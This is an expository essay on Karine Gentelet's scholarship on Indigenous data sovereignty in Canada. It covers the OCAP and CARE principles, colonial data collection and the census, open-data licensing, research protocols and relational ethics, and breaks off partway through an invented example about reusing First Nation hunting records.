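# Karine Gentelet on Indigenous data sovereignty and artificial intelligence

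## Karine Gentelet and the principles of Indigenous data governance

Karine Gentelet is a sociologist and full professor in the Department of Social Sciences at the Université du Québec en Outaouais, in Canada. Gentelet writes on the rights of Indigenous peoples, the ethics of research among them, and the effects of artificial intelligence on groups that have little say in how others use it. Governments, universities and companies hold much information about the First Peoples of Canada (Gentelet's collective term for First Nations, Inuit and Métis), and they increasingly use digital data to make decisions. Gentelet argues, mostly with co-authors, that First Peoples should govern the data that describe them. Indigenous organisations and scholars developed this idea from the 1990s onwards, and Gentelet writes about it explicitly as a non-Indigenous ally.

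### Career

Gentelet worked on human rights and research ethics before she turned to AI. According to the University of Ottawa's profile *Karine Gentelet*, she has worked with Amnesty International since 2007 and belongs to CIERA, an Indigenous studies research centre shared by several universities. Research ethics in this setting concerns practical questions about who chooses the subject of a study, who agrees to it, and who keeps the results. In much of her later writing on AI, Gentelet asks the same questions about databases and algorithms.

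Gentelet held the Abeona-ENS-OBVIA chair in social justice and artificial intelligence from September 2020 to 2022. The chair is named after the Abeona foundation, the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Obvia, the Quebec-based observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology. *Keynote speech 1*, a speaker's biography from the Brussels AI institute FARI, calls the same post a "Visiting Professorship", while other biographies call it a "chair".

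Gentelet has been Obvia's scientific director for collaboration with civil society since November 2023. Obvia used this title, in French, when it reported on the India AI Impact Summit of 2026, and the Ottawa and Brussels biographies give it with small differences in the English wording. Some descriptions of Obvia's leadership use the term "co-directors", probably because the announcements in autumn 2023 did. The Montreal research centre CIRANO used the word for the whole new team in *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023).

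### Main writings

Most of Gentelet's recent work concerns marginalized groups in general. The Cyberjustice Laboratory, where Gentelet leads a project on the empowerment of such groups, keeps a dated list of publications on its page *Karine Gentelet*. With the works that appear elsewhere, the order is roughly this:

- 2020: a report on the blind spots of technological responses to COVID-19, and, with Benoit Dupont and Pierre-Luc Déziel, an analysis of a contact-notification app that the Montreal AI institute Mila had proposed. Neither has Indigenous data as its subject.
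- 2021: an article with Alexandra Bahary-Dionne, then a doctoral student in law, on First Peoples' strategies for digital data. This one is about Indigenous data from beginning to end.
- 2023: the collective book *Les intelligences artificielles au prisme de la justice sociale*, which Gentelet edited, and a guide to including the needs and values of marginalized or under-represented groups.
- 2024: *Social Justice, Resistance and Data Activism*, on the data projects of marginalized groups, and a reference directory on digital and AI ethics for First Nations in Quebec, which Gentelet compiled with nine others.
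- 2025: the collective position paper *The Digital Territory of First Nations Quebec-Labrador*, which again deals directly with Indigenous data.
- 2026: *Social Justice Through Digital Empowerment*, a journal article on digital justice initiatives by and for marginalized groups.

Two other pieces are more general. *Élargir les imaginaires démocratiques et renforcer la société civile*, by Gentelet and Rurka, sets out conditions for civil society to participate effectively in decisions about AI. An article Gentelet wrote with Sandrine Lambert, which Obvia lists as *Social Justice: the Blind Spot of the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, discusses groups that digital technologies leave invisible.

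That leaves three works on Indigenous data. The directory is a bibliography, and the position paper presents a collective's views. Only the 2021 article, *Stratégies des Premiers Peuples au Canada concernant les données numériques* (Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, 2021), sets out an extended argument of Gentelet's own, shared with one co-author. They write that the argument grew out of the first phase of a five-year project on marginalized communities, in which they searched the web between May 2019 and March 2020 for digital initiatives by and for such groups. First Peoples were one of several cases in that project, though one with its own history.

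The chair's 2023 book, *Les intelligences artificielles au prisme de la justice sociale*, followed a call for contributions in November 2020. The Presses de l'Université Laval published it, with texts in French and English. UBC Press describes it as a multidisciplinary collection that brings solidarity and dignity into the discussion of AI alongside justice and fairness. One chapter, *La gouvernance par l’intelligence artificielle* (Bouchard and Bernatchez, 2023), treats citizen participation as a way of learning social justice. Whether any chapter deals with Indigenous data is uncertain. The description mentions no Indigenous subject, and the four subject headings in BAnQ's *Bibliographie du Québec* (2023), the national library's record of new books, cover the social, moral and legal sides of AI and social justice. Headings this broad could easily leave out the subject of a single chapter,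 so they are weak evidence either way. It is safer to count the book among the general works.

### Indigenous data sovereignty as a collective right

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to control data about their members, lands and knowledge. Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024), in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, define it as a right to "govern the collection, ownership, and application" of datasets made with or about Indigenous communities, their lands and their non-human relations. Data governance refers to the rules and bodies that decide how people collect, store, use and share data. A nation might have a strong claim to sovereignty but lack the staff, servers and bylaws to govern its data.

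The First Nations Information Governance Centre (in French, the Centre de gouvernance de l'information des Premières Nations) is a non-profit with a mandate from First Nations chiefs. Its *Le respect de la souveraineté des données des Premières Nations* lists three kinds of First Nations data: information about members, such as health, work and housing; information that comes from First Nations, such as languages, songs and dances; and information about reserves and traditional lands, waters and resources. A soil survey can therefore be First Nations data even if it names no one.

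Canada's federal Privacy Act, like most privacy statutes, instead protects information about an identifiable individual. Suppose that a hundred people in a small community each agree to a health survey, and the researchers publish only a rate of alcoholism for the whole community. No reader can identify a participant, but the figure still reflects on everyone who lives there, including people who never answered a question. The community as a body also had no say in whether the study should happen or how the researchers should present it. Individual consent does not address that kind of harm, nor does it help much with the soil survey, which describes no individual.

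In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre names three cases behind this worry: a study of alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska, in the 1970s, blood research among the Nuu-chah-nulth in the 1980s, and a diabetes study of the Havasupai in Arizona in the 1990s. Members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood for diabetes research, but researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration. The migration research had implications for the tribe's own account of its origins.

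The Centre goes further and states that no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights and interests in its information. This broad claim is hard to reconcile with the Centre's own French article, which bases ownership of data partly on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and on constitutional and treaty rights. It is more defensible to say that privacy statutes based on individual consent generally do not give a community a say of its own.

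The First Nations Information Governance Centre specifies who exercises collective rights over data. Its *Stratégie de gouvernance des données des Premières Nations* (2020) uses "rights holders" mainly for First Nations governments and, by extension, for their citizens. It also defines First Nations data to include data about individuals, so a nation's government and its members can disagree about the same data. For example, a member may want to give a medical record to a study that the government has turned down. The Centre compares a community's ownership of its information to a person's ownership of personal information. This suggests that both rights apply and that a researcher needs consent from both the nation and the member, but it does not resolve disagreements between them.

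This position also differs somewhat from the language of Gentelet's wider project. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne define marginalized groups by the domination they have suffered, and they include colonized peoples among them. The Centre argues from nationhood, reasoning that First Nations govern their people and territory and need data to do so. On that basis, a nation can claim at least partial ownership of a public database, rather than only ask for better representation in it, as a marginalized group can. The 2021 article contains both arguments, but the argument from nationhood carries more legal and political weight.

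### OCAP

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession (PCAP in French). It is the best-known set of rules for First Nations data in Canada, and the 2021 article relies on it.

*Ownership* is the relationship between First Nations and their knowledge, data and information. A community owns its information collectively, including what outsiders such as government officials, archaeologists, businesses and university researchers have gathered or taken.

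The principle of *control* means that First Nations may seek to control decisions at every stage of research and information management that affects them, from planning and review to the handling of the results. An archive that decides by itself to publish or destroy First Nations records it holds breaches this principle, whatever its reasons.

*Access* means that First Nations must be able to get their information wherever it is held. They also decide who else may see it, and can withdraw that permission later.

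*Possession* means physical control, for example of a mask, a tape recording or a file on a server the nation owns. The Centre describes it as the mechanism by which a nation can assert and protect its ownership. Without it, the other three principles depend heavily on the goodwill of whoever runs the server. An outside institution may hold the data only as a steward and with the nation's consent.

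The principles grew out of a dispute over statistics. In 1994 the federal government excluded First Nations people living on reserve from three major population surveys. Two years later the Assembly of First Nations (AFN), the Canada-wide body of chiefs, formed a National Steering Committee to design a health survey that First Nations would run. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our History* dates OCAP to a meeting of this committee in 1998. The Centre credits the first version, "OCA", to Cathryn George, who represented the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians; the committee added the P soon afterwards. Nancy Gros-Louis McHugh, who also sat on the committee, later compiled the 2024 directory with Gentelet and others. The AFN chiefs voted in 2009 to create the Centre, which incorporated in 2010 to protect and promote OCAP.

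Accounts of the dates vary. Chiefs of Ontario's *Research & Data Management* dates "OCA" to 1997 and the addition of the P to a year later. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne are further off. They write that work on the principles began in the early 2000s and ended in 2014, although their only cited source is the Centre's own website. They probably took 2014 from the trademark, since the Canadian Intellectual Property Office registered the OCAP and PCAP logos in August of that year and approved the acronyms in August 2015. Registering a logo does not complete a set of principles, so the Centre's chronology is more reliable. The earlier date would have strengthened their argument that First Peoples took charge of their data early on.

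The Centre applied for the OCAP trademark after finding that researchers and others were distorting what OCAP meant, and it insists that these are "First Nations—not Indigenous" principles. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, however, present them as a way for First Peoples as a whole to gain full control of their data, which extends OCAP to Inuit and Métis, for whom the Centre does not claim to speak. Each First Nation may interpret the principles in its own way, and some have passed privacy laws or set up research review committees to put them into effect.

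### CARE

CARE, the international counterpart, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An Indigenous data sovereignty group within the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes sharing research data, drafted the principles, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released them in 2019. The drafters were responding to the FAIR principles of 2016, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers the condition of the data but not who gains from its reuse or who has the power to refuse it.

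*Collective benefit* means that people should design and use data systems in ways that benefit Indigenous peoples. *Authority to control* recognises Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in their data and their power to govern that data. *Responsibility* requires those who work with the data to show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination, and to build respectful relationships and local skills. *Ethics* puts the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned when the data were collected.

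The second CARE principle, authority to control, covers much of what OCAP is about. The other three concern purpose and conduct, for which OCAP has no separate principles, though the Centre does connect OCAP with community benefit and the avoidance of harm. CARE has no equivalent to OCAP's principle of possession. A university could follow CARE closely and still keep the data on its own machines, whereas under OCAP it would need the nation's consent to act as steward. CARE also addresses Indigenous peoples worldwide, so it can cover Inuit and Métis data without OCAP's difficulty over scope.

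Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne's May 2021 article does not name CARE, although the principles had been public for more than a year. Its account of the duties that connect people to data is close to the last two CARE principles, responsibility and ethics, but it draws on other writers, among them Angie Abdilla, Kim TallBear and Jason Edward Lewis. In the First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission's directory, *Digital and Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2024), Gentelet and the other compilers list at least two papers on CARE with Stephanie Russo Carroll as first author. One, from 2021, is about using CARE together with FAIR, and the other, from 2022, is about applying CARE through tribal research codes. Inclusion in the directory does not imply endorsement, since the compilers also list the World Bank's page on data privacy.

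## How data collection served colonial control

Gentelet's argument for data control by First Peoples begins with the history of colonial data collection. In the 2021 article, Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne write that colonial powers have produced data about First Peoples since the beginning of colonisation in order to subjugate them. They call this informational colonialism (*colonialisme informationnel*), meaning that outsiders collect and use data about First Peoples in ways that support colonial rule. Other writers on the subject use the language of extraction, though Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne do not call the practice "extractive". For instance, Hackett and Olson (2019) write in *Dissemination of Open Geospatial Data under the Open Government Licence-Canada* that data were "regularly extracted from First Nations".

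### From categories to policy and back

The article describes a self-reinforcing process, although it never lists the steps in order. The process starts when outsiders choose the categories. Explorers drew maps, officials of Indian affairs kept files, prospectors recorded resources and academics described customs. According to Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, these outsiders' methods reflected Western and religious ideas and took no account of the political and legal systems of the peoples they described.

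A scholar who looks for a European form of government and finds something else will probably record a failing. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne go further and accuse academics of aiming to show that Indigenous governance was defective, so as to formalise the taking of land. In their clearest example, colonial observers took the nomadism of some groups as proof that nobody occupied the territory. This justified giving it to settlers, who would supposedly make better use of its resources. The groups did move, but the observers were wrong to define occupation as staying in one place.

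The state then used such findings to justify segregation and assimilation. It gathered all files on Indigenous people in one administrative body, mainly under the Indian Act, the principal federal law on First Nations. Officials therefore handled these data separately from other Canadians' data and used them to make policy only for Indigenous people.

That policy in turn shaped the data collected next. Once a statute defines who is an "Indian", officials count the people who fit the definition, and the count makes the definition look like a fact about the population. Treating Indigenous people separately also encouraged beliefs about their bodies, such as a supposed weakness against viruses or alcohol. Someone who holds such a belief is more likely to commission a study of alcoholism in an Indigenous town than in a neighbouring non-Indigenous one.

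This account is more convincing about effects than about intentions. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne rely on other scholars' histories and present no archival evidence, yet they attribute a single purpose to centuries of record-keeping. A missionary's dictionary or a trader's ledger surely had other purposes too, even if an official later found a use for it. But their argument doesn't need the claim about purpose, because it is enough that the state controlled the categories and acted on the results.

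### The census

The article's modern example is the national census. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, citing Norris, Clatworthy and Peters (2013), write that Statistics Canada's categories failed to capture the identities of Indigenous people in cities. The categories also excluded people who identified as Indigenous but had no formal tie to a reserve community, such as Métis people whose origins the Indian Act does not recognise.

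This no longer describes the census. Statistics Canada's *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population* (2025) describes a form on which people report whether they are First Nations, Métis or Inuit, with a separate question about Registered or Treaty Indian status. A Métis person in Winnipeg with no link to any reserve can therefore appear in the results. In 2021 the agency added questions about membership in a Métis organisation or Settlement and enrolment under an Inuit land claims agreement. The authors write about the categories in the past tense but do not say when they changed.

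For 2026 the agency removed "North American Indian" from the question on Indigenous groups and "Indian band" from the one on First Nation membership. "Indian" remains in the question about legal status, with a note explaining why. The 2026 form also lets people who report an Indigenous identity answer the question on population group, a less visible change that may matter more. Earlier forms made them skip that question, so a person who was both Cree and Black could not record being Black there.

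Statistics Canada's *Regional Discussion Report* (2024) describes meetings about these changes with members of Indigenous communities across the country between November 2022 and March 2023. The agency then tested new wording in a trial census of about 222,000 households. But it still writes the final questions and keeps the answers, so this consultation falls short of the control that OCAP requires.

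Self-identification also complicates comparisons between censuses because some people change their answers. *Response mobility to Indigenous identification questions in Canada, 2016 to 2021* (Robertson, 2026) studies how moves between Indigenous and non-Indigenous responses change the size and make-up of the counted population. An apparent rise in Indigenous incomes, for example, could partly reflect changes in who identified as Indigenous. A nation that keeps its own membership list might count a different population.

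Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, citing a history of the census by Hubner, write that certain individuals and communities systematically refuse to take part in order to reaffirm their political sovereignty. Hubner's history ends in 2006, so it cannot show how common refusal is now. At least one nation evidently did not regard taking part as giving up sovereignty. Statistics Canada's *Enumeration in First Nations communities* (2026), a notice on the website of the Chippewas of Nawash Unceded First Nation in Ontario, announced that collection there would begin on 7 May 2026. It told residents that census data help local leaders plan housing, schools and health care, and it also mentioned negotiation.

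A community that refuses to take part in data collection keeps its information from the state, but planners may then know less about its housing or its children. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne do not discuss this drawback. They object that officials and researchers keep using the results even though the data represent Indigenous realities only in part. They write that this reinforces a form of systemic informational discrimination.

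They do not define the phrase, but they probably call the harm informational because it comes from what the figures leave out, and systemic because nobody needs to intend it. A statistician publishes an incomplete table, a researcher cites it, and a ministry plans from the research, all in good faith. This mechanism is plausible, but the article gives no example of a budget or programme that went wrong in this way and does not establish how much damage resulted.

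### The COVID-19 report

Gentelet had looked at gaps in data a year earlier, in a study of marginalized groups in general. In *Les angles morts des réponses technologiques à la pandémie de COVID-19*, Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet (2020) examined how digital responses to the pandemic affected people who were already worse off. From April to August 2020, as part of Obvia's work on the pandemic, they reviewed existing studies, statistics and press reports, along with Obvia's own inventories of new technologies. They sorted these technologies by purpose, such as enforcing quarantine, tracing contacts and triaging hospital patients, and asked whom each might exclude or misrepresent.

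They distinguish three levels of digital divide. The first is access to equipment and the internet. More than 81 percent of adults in Quebec had a computer, but only 63 percent of those with incomes under 20,000 dollars had one at home. The second is the ability to use the technology for one's own needs, such as finding reliable health information. The third is in the data themselves, where some groups are missing or misrepresented. The levels are connected, since a person without a smartphone leaves less data to analyse.

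Their main finding is that the people most at risk from the virus were often the least likely to benefit from the technology. In Montréal-Nord, a poor district of Montreal, the infection rate in late July 2020 was 3,083 per 100,000 residents, more than twice the average of 1,381. Up to 30 percent of residents had no regular internet access, yet when local politicians complained about a lack of information on testing sites, the health authority pointed to its website. Notification apps could also produce more false alarms for poor people in crowded housing and front-line jobs, because Bluetooth does not detect a mask or a thin wall between two flats.

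Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet say little about First Peoples in the report. They mention poor internet connections in remote communities and list Indigenous people among those under-represented in medical databases. They also describe how analysts in Montreal estimated the effect of the virus on different groups by combining health data for each district with the census. Indigenous residents make up too small a share of any district for this method to show how many fell ill. Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet conclude that governments should collect racial and socioeconomic data systematically, and that the groups concerned should help interpret the data. They do not propose that these groups own the data, an idea that first appears in Gentelet's work on digital data in the 2021 article.

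### What follows for AI

The 2021 article barely discusses AI, mentioning it only in the description of the wider project and in a list of systems that process data. The 2020 report is a better source for Gentelet's view of how AI inherits bias, and its examples come mostly from American medicine. In one, hospitals used a program to decide which patients should receive extra care. Its developers treated high past spending on health care as a sign of illness. White Americans tended to spend more than Black Americans in similar health, because they earned more, so the program generally ranked white patients ahead.

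Some researchers try to solve such problems with more representative data. Others reply that even accurate data record an unjust past, so a system trained to continue past trends will continue the injustice. Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet lean towards the second view. They want affected groups to take part before anyone builds a system, including in deciding whether to build it.

Neither text applies this to AI systems trained on data about First Peoples in Canada, but the argument can be extended to them. A province might train a model on past clinic visits to predict where it will need new clinics. A remote community whose members rarely saw a doctor, because the nearest one was hours away, would look healthy. If the community had also refused the census, the model might underestimate its population. Records from the Indian Act's separate administration may be complete, but they contain the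 state's categories, and a model trained on them would learn those categories.

More data could help fill the gaps, but it would not fix the categories. An engineer who finds too few Indigenous patients in a dataset will usually want to add more, but under OCAP a First Nation may decline to provide the data. A more representative model does not by itself give the nation a reason to agree.

### Open data

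Governments increasingly publish their data for anyone to reuse. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne cite a 2018 paper by Córdova that criticizes this policy for directing public attention to access and away from the data's quality and omissions. They also cite Córdova's warning that information governments put online can expose confidential matters, such as medicinal knowledge or details relevant to a land claim.

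Córdova's criticism about attention is a sound warning against treating publication as sufficient, but it gives no reason to keep data closed, since outsiders can hardly complain about an omission in a dataset they are not allowed to see. Statistics Canada notes that users of its census data had pointed out the gap left by the skipped question on population group. Publication thus helped to expose the omission, although the gap lasted through several censuses before the agency acted. Users are also less likely to notice that an entire community is missing than that a question is missing from a form.

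The general case for open data is strong. In a guidebook, the Government of Canada (2023) describes data as assets that can improve outcomes for communities, particularly when the public can reuse them. Hackett and Olson add that openness lets people monitor a government and hold it to account. First Nations can also benefit from open data, for instance when they need maps and environmental records to respond to a proposed mine.

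The warning about exposure is harder to answer. Hackett and Olson's study, written at the Firelight Group and published by the federal department Natural Resources Canada, is the most useful source on it. The study compares OCAP with the Open Government Licence – Canada, the standard licence for federal open data. It is desk research and covers only First Nations and only geospatial data, meaning data tied to places.

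The licence lets anyone in the world copy, change and distribute the information for any lawful purpose, including commercial ones, provided they credit the source. If a map of burial sites and hunting routes were released under these terms, a mining company could combine it with its own surveys and sell the result, and the First Nation could not stop it. The nation would lose control of the information and the power to decide who has access to it. Possession would mean little too, since copies could be on any number of servers. The licence is also perpetual, so the nation could not withdraw its permission later, as OCAP allows.

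Hackett and Olson see some overlap on ownership, because the licence requires users to name the source. This is generous, since a credit line does not give anyone a say over use, and they themselves write that the legal rights belong to whoever invested in selecting and arranging the data, not to the contributor. They also point out that people with the same permission to use data may not be equally able to use it. About 18 percent of Canada's population had little or no internet connection at the time, and First Nations made up a large part of that group. A company with good mapping software could thus get more out of a First Nation's open data than the nation itself.

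They nevertheless think OCAP and open data can coexist if each First Nation decides what to release and when. A nation could, for example, share some records only with named partners. They also suggest looking into special licences for First Nations data.

Hackett and Olson's example of a working compromise is Mackenzie DataStream, an online database of water quality in the Mackenzie River basin in northern Canada. The Gordon Foundation and the Government of the Northwest Territories launched it in 2016, and by 2019 it held measurements from 24 Indigenous and non-Indigenous communities. Sharing is unusually well justified here because water that one community pollutes or protects flows on to the next. Contributors choose between a licence that requires credit and one that places the data in the public domain. Hackett and Olson write that contributors keep ownership of their data, but this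 is difficult to reconcile with the public-domain option, which waives all rights.

DataStream works largely because measurements of river water are not sensitive. A community that wants to keep a dataset out of the open licence has to request and justify an exemption. Under OCAP, the person asking for the data would have to justify the request instead.

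## How First Peoples can govern data about themselves

To remedy informational colonialism, Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne propose that First Peoples control data through institutions, such as research protocols and OCAP, that draw on Indigenous ways of knowing. The pairing of institutions with ways of knowing comes from Ricaurte, who argued in a 2019 article on data and colonial power that alternative structures make room for knowledge the dominant system has pushed aside. Ways of knowing alone would not stop a university from publishing a First Nation's database, but if the new institutions don't draw on them, a band council might end up running a database that still uses the ministry's old categories.

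### Eight strategies

The evidence for the remedy comes from the project's web search of 2019 and 2020. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne searched Google in French and English with combinations of terms such as "artificial intelligence", "social justice" and "marginalized communities". They followed up partners and conference programmes mentioned on the sites they found, and searched the academic database ProQuest for work on data justice and data activism. With the help of earlier research, they sorted what marginalized groups of all kinds were doing into eight strategies:

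- Data witnessing: a group gathers data on injustices that the state documents badly or not at all.
- Data representation: a group works against its own disappearance from official data.
- Counter-surveillance: people monitor the governments and companies whose large datasets affect them.
- Popular education: people learn to use digital data, including open data, and to recognise the risks.
- Data sovereignty: a group regains control and possession of data about itself, sometimes with added measures to protect its cultural rights.
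- Digital security: a group encodes its data so that others cannot use them to watch its members.
- Counter-mapping: a group collects its own data and draws its own maps to correct false accounts of its situation.
- Participatory design: members of a group help to design the systems that process their data, and the developers assist them instead of deciding for them.

Most initiatives combined several strategies or moved from one to another as needs changed. A First Nation that maps the damage from a mine and keeps the files on its own server uses at least three. The categories also overlap in principle, so the list works better as an inventory of methods than as a classification. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne write that every initiative sought control of data, which makes data sovereignty the goal of all the strategies as well as one of them.

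According to the article, several Indigenous groups in Canada use these strategies. Their initiatives differed from those of other groups by focusing on territory, which they sought to defend, preserve or secure access to. Some collected large volumes of data on how people use the land, or evidence of sites that logging, oil or mining had damaged. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne mention the rights of the people who frequent a territory and those of the territory itself, such as the right to have its ecosystems preserved.

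They don't explain directly why territory matters so much, but their history of colonial data suggests a reason. If officials once took nomadism as proof that land was empty, a dated record of camps and trapping routes is evidence that people were using it. Such a record is also useful today when a company applies to build a road.

It is hard to know how far to trust the finding about territory, because Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne name none of the initiatives they found and give no number beyond "several". They cite ethics, confidentiality and security, and explain that they had not yet made the research agreements they intended to make with the groups concerned. This is a good reason, since naming the groups without asking would have repeated a habit they criticise, but it also means that nobody else can check the result. Their search was also limited to what Google could find online. It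 would have missed a nation that keeps its land-use database entirely to itself, which may be the best example of control.

### The 2026 article

The later study added interviews. Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne (2026), in *Social Justice Through Digital Empowerment*, conclude that digital initiatives by marginalized groups reflect and strengthen the groups' values and ways of knowing. They also find that these initiatives help people challenge exclusion, assert data sovereignty and take part in politics. Lily-Canelle Mathieu, the new co-author, is a doctoral student in anthropology at McGill University.

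Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne describe their method in an open research brief, *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a tool for social justice*. The Cyberjustice Laboratory, in *New article from Karine Gentelet* (2026), recommends the brief as a companion to the article. For the brief, the researchers continued the web survey into 2021, including only ongoing initiatives by and for marginalized groups that used AI or other digital technology for social justice. Between 2020 and 2022, they held about a dozen semi-structured interviews with people involved in some of these initiatives, to learn how the initiatives worked and who else took part.

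The eight strategies became six functions. Representation and sovereignty were merged into one, and mobilizing citizens was added. Digital security no longer had its own heading. Participatory design broadened into "justice by design", in which a community shapes a tool to fit its own view of justice. The authors observed that communities stayed closely involved in managing their data and that some initiatives chose not to work with certain institutions. They recommend giving communities a place in governance and decisions, "not just in consultations", and avoiding large-scale initiatives where possible.

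The interviews improve on a web search, because websites seldom explain who makes the decisions. But a dozen interviews is few for so many settings, and people involved in a project are likely to think well of it. The brief lists greater trust among the communities served, but offers no comparison with other services. The evidence for Canada is also thin. The brief's map labels seventeen countries, from Bolivia to Cambodia, but apparently not Canada. The study therefore supports the general claim that marginalized groups can run their own digital tools, but adds little about First Peoples.

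The advice to stay small is also hard to apply to Indigenous data governance. A community can map its own trapping routes, but a health survey that compares First Nations across Canada needs a large organisation and common rules.

### Research protocols

For institutions, the 2021 article draws on research ethics. Its main example is the *First Nations in Quebec and Labrador's Research Protocol* (2014), a set of rules and model contracts from the Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador (AFNQL), the regional body of chiefs. The AFNQL wrote it mainly for communities that receive requests from researchers, and revised it from a 2005 version. The protocol lists Gentelet, then at the Université de Montréal, among the "other contributors", not in the expert group or the drafting team. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne describe the protocol fairly, but they are not quite outside observers, and they do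 not mention Gentelet's contribution when they cite it.

Under the protocol, researchers should normally write to the band council before they have settled the details of the topic. The community can examine the subject, the methods, the choice of participants and the expected benefits, and it agrees with the researchers on who will own the results. The community must consent in writing, and each participant must also consent. Depending on the study, the right "community" to ask may be a group of elders or certain families rather than the band council.

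During the project, community members ideally help write the questionnaires and consent forms. They take part in the analysis as much as agreed and check the results before the researchers interpret them. An interpreter may know that an Innu answer lost its meaning when translated into French. If the researchers and the community still disagree, the researchers should report the community's view accurately, and the community can dissociate itself from the findings.

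Once the work is finished, the community should see the conclusions before anyone else. Under the AFNQL's model contract, the researchers may not publish without the community's consent, and the data normally go to the community. The AFNQL states that a community may leave a project at any time without giving reasons, but the contract requires a party that ends the agreement to justify its decision in writing. A community that adopted the contract unchanged would weaken its own right to leave.

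Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne write that such protocols are now imposed in nearly every discipline that collects data on First Peoples, and that the support of the main funding agencies makes them durable. The first claim seems too strong, since the AFNQL only asked scientists to take its protocol into account as they would other guidelines, and acknowledged that it was still hard to put into practice.

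The funding agencies have considerable power, however. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)* is the research ethics policy of three federal agencies, and institutions must follow it as a condition of funding. It requires researchers to seek engagement with an Indigenous community whenever their work is likely to affect the community's welfare. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, one of the three agencies, funds Gentelet's project.

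Engagement under the federal policy can give a community much less than control. It can range from sharing information to shared leadership, and a community may simply note that a project exists and not object. A researcher could therefore satisfy the funder without accepting the AFNQL's terms on ownership or publication. The agencies state that their policy does not replace Indigenous peoples' own ethical guidance, so a community may negotiate for more, but the outcome depends on what it can insist on.

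### OCAP as a system of norms

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne describe OCAP as a system of norms (*système normatif*) because it applies to every stage of handling data and determines both the quality and the purpose of data governance. OCAP concerns who has the right to make decisions about access, and in whose interest, whereas a password is a tool for carrying out those decisions.

The Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador turns the principles into questions for researchers. A community can ask where the data will be kept, what will happen to them when the project ends, and whether the First Nation can make a third party destroy its copy. If the project's leader has no good answers, the community can turn the project down without going to court.

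The AFNQL calls the OCAP principles value statements, and they gain legal force mainly through contracts, so the word "system" may still make OCAP sound more settled than it is. Under the AFNQL's model data-sharing agreement, a First Nation that finds serious misuse can give its partner 60 days to correct it. After that, the band council can revoke the licence, and the partner has ten days to destroy every copy and provide a sworn declaration.

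A contract of this kind binds only those who sign it. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne concede that the protocols generally cover only university, public and semi-public research. They answer that research provides a model for lasting forms of data governance, and the later AI guidelines for First Nations in Quebec do build on research ethics. But a community can bargain with researchers because they need to talk to its members, whereas a company can copy information from public websites without anyone's cooperation.

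### Relational ethics

OCAP sets out what First Nations may claim from others. The second half of Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne's argument concerns duties, which they call an ethics of the relation (*éthique de la relation*) and draw from writings by Abdilla, TallBear, and Lewis and colleagues.

In some Indigenous ways of knowing, they explain, humans are one kind of being among many, along with animals, plants, water, rocks and ancestors. Each exists through its relations with the others. A hunter depends on game, the game depends on plants, and the hunter also relies on earlier generations' knowledge of where to hunt. These relations bring duties. People should take in proportion to what they give, and a relation is legitimate if it follows an established pattern and benefits both sides. Hunting according to need and season, for example, lets plants and animals recover, so there is well-fed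 game the following year.

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne extend this to data. Data reflect the circumstances in which people produced them, so the link between people and the data about them is another relation in the same network, with the same duties. Those duties also cover how others use the data, and they still apply when someone copies them or uses them for a new purpose. The people the data describe should also help govern them.

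The article even suggests that data have agency of their own. It is unclear what this adds in practice, since data cannot object to how they are used, and the argument does not need it. The same number of moose kills can mean different things in a year of deep snow and in a mild winter, so someone who interprets the figure without considering its place and season will probably misread it. The people who live there will bear the consequences.

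In this account, people uphold the norms through their own conduct, with no outside enforcement. That may be enough in a community whose members share the norms. An analyst at a forestry company probably does not share those norms, which is a good reason to combine relational ethics with protocols and OCAP.

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne write nearly all of this in the conditional. They say Indigenous ways of knowing "would" make it possible to rethink data governance, and they describe no working database governed this way. They end more boldly, writing that it is almost certainly a matter of time before such arrangements develop for digital data, but their evidence supports the more cautious claim.

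Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne also generalize across many peoples. They acknowledge differences, claim only some common tendencies, and often write "certain" First Peoples. Yet they never name a nation whose ethics they are describing, and a Métis settlement and an Innu community may not agree on what people owe to data. The AFNQL generalizes similarly, writing that spiritual beliefs vary greatly between First Nations but that all share a sense of close ties between forms of life, so the idea of a common core does not come only from outsiders. But the AFNQL then leaves each nation to explain its own knowledge, whereas Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne derive a rule for data directly from the common core.

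This step needs particular care because they write as allies. They declare that position in the first line of the abstract but do not say what it commits them to. They partly show this in how they work, by relying on Indigenous scholars for the central ideas, withholding the names of initiatives and promising formal agreements. The AFNQL would also want community partners to check an interpretation before publication. They report no such check, though an article based on published literature has no single community to ask.

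### An invented example: reusing hunting records

This example is invented, not taken from Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne. Sixty hunters from one First Nation agree to record their routes, camps and kills for a university study of how logging roads affect moose. The university removes the names and destroys the key linking them to the records. Five years later, another university team wants to train a model on the records to predict where moose gather, and a forestry company plans to use the predictions when it lays out new roads.

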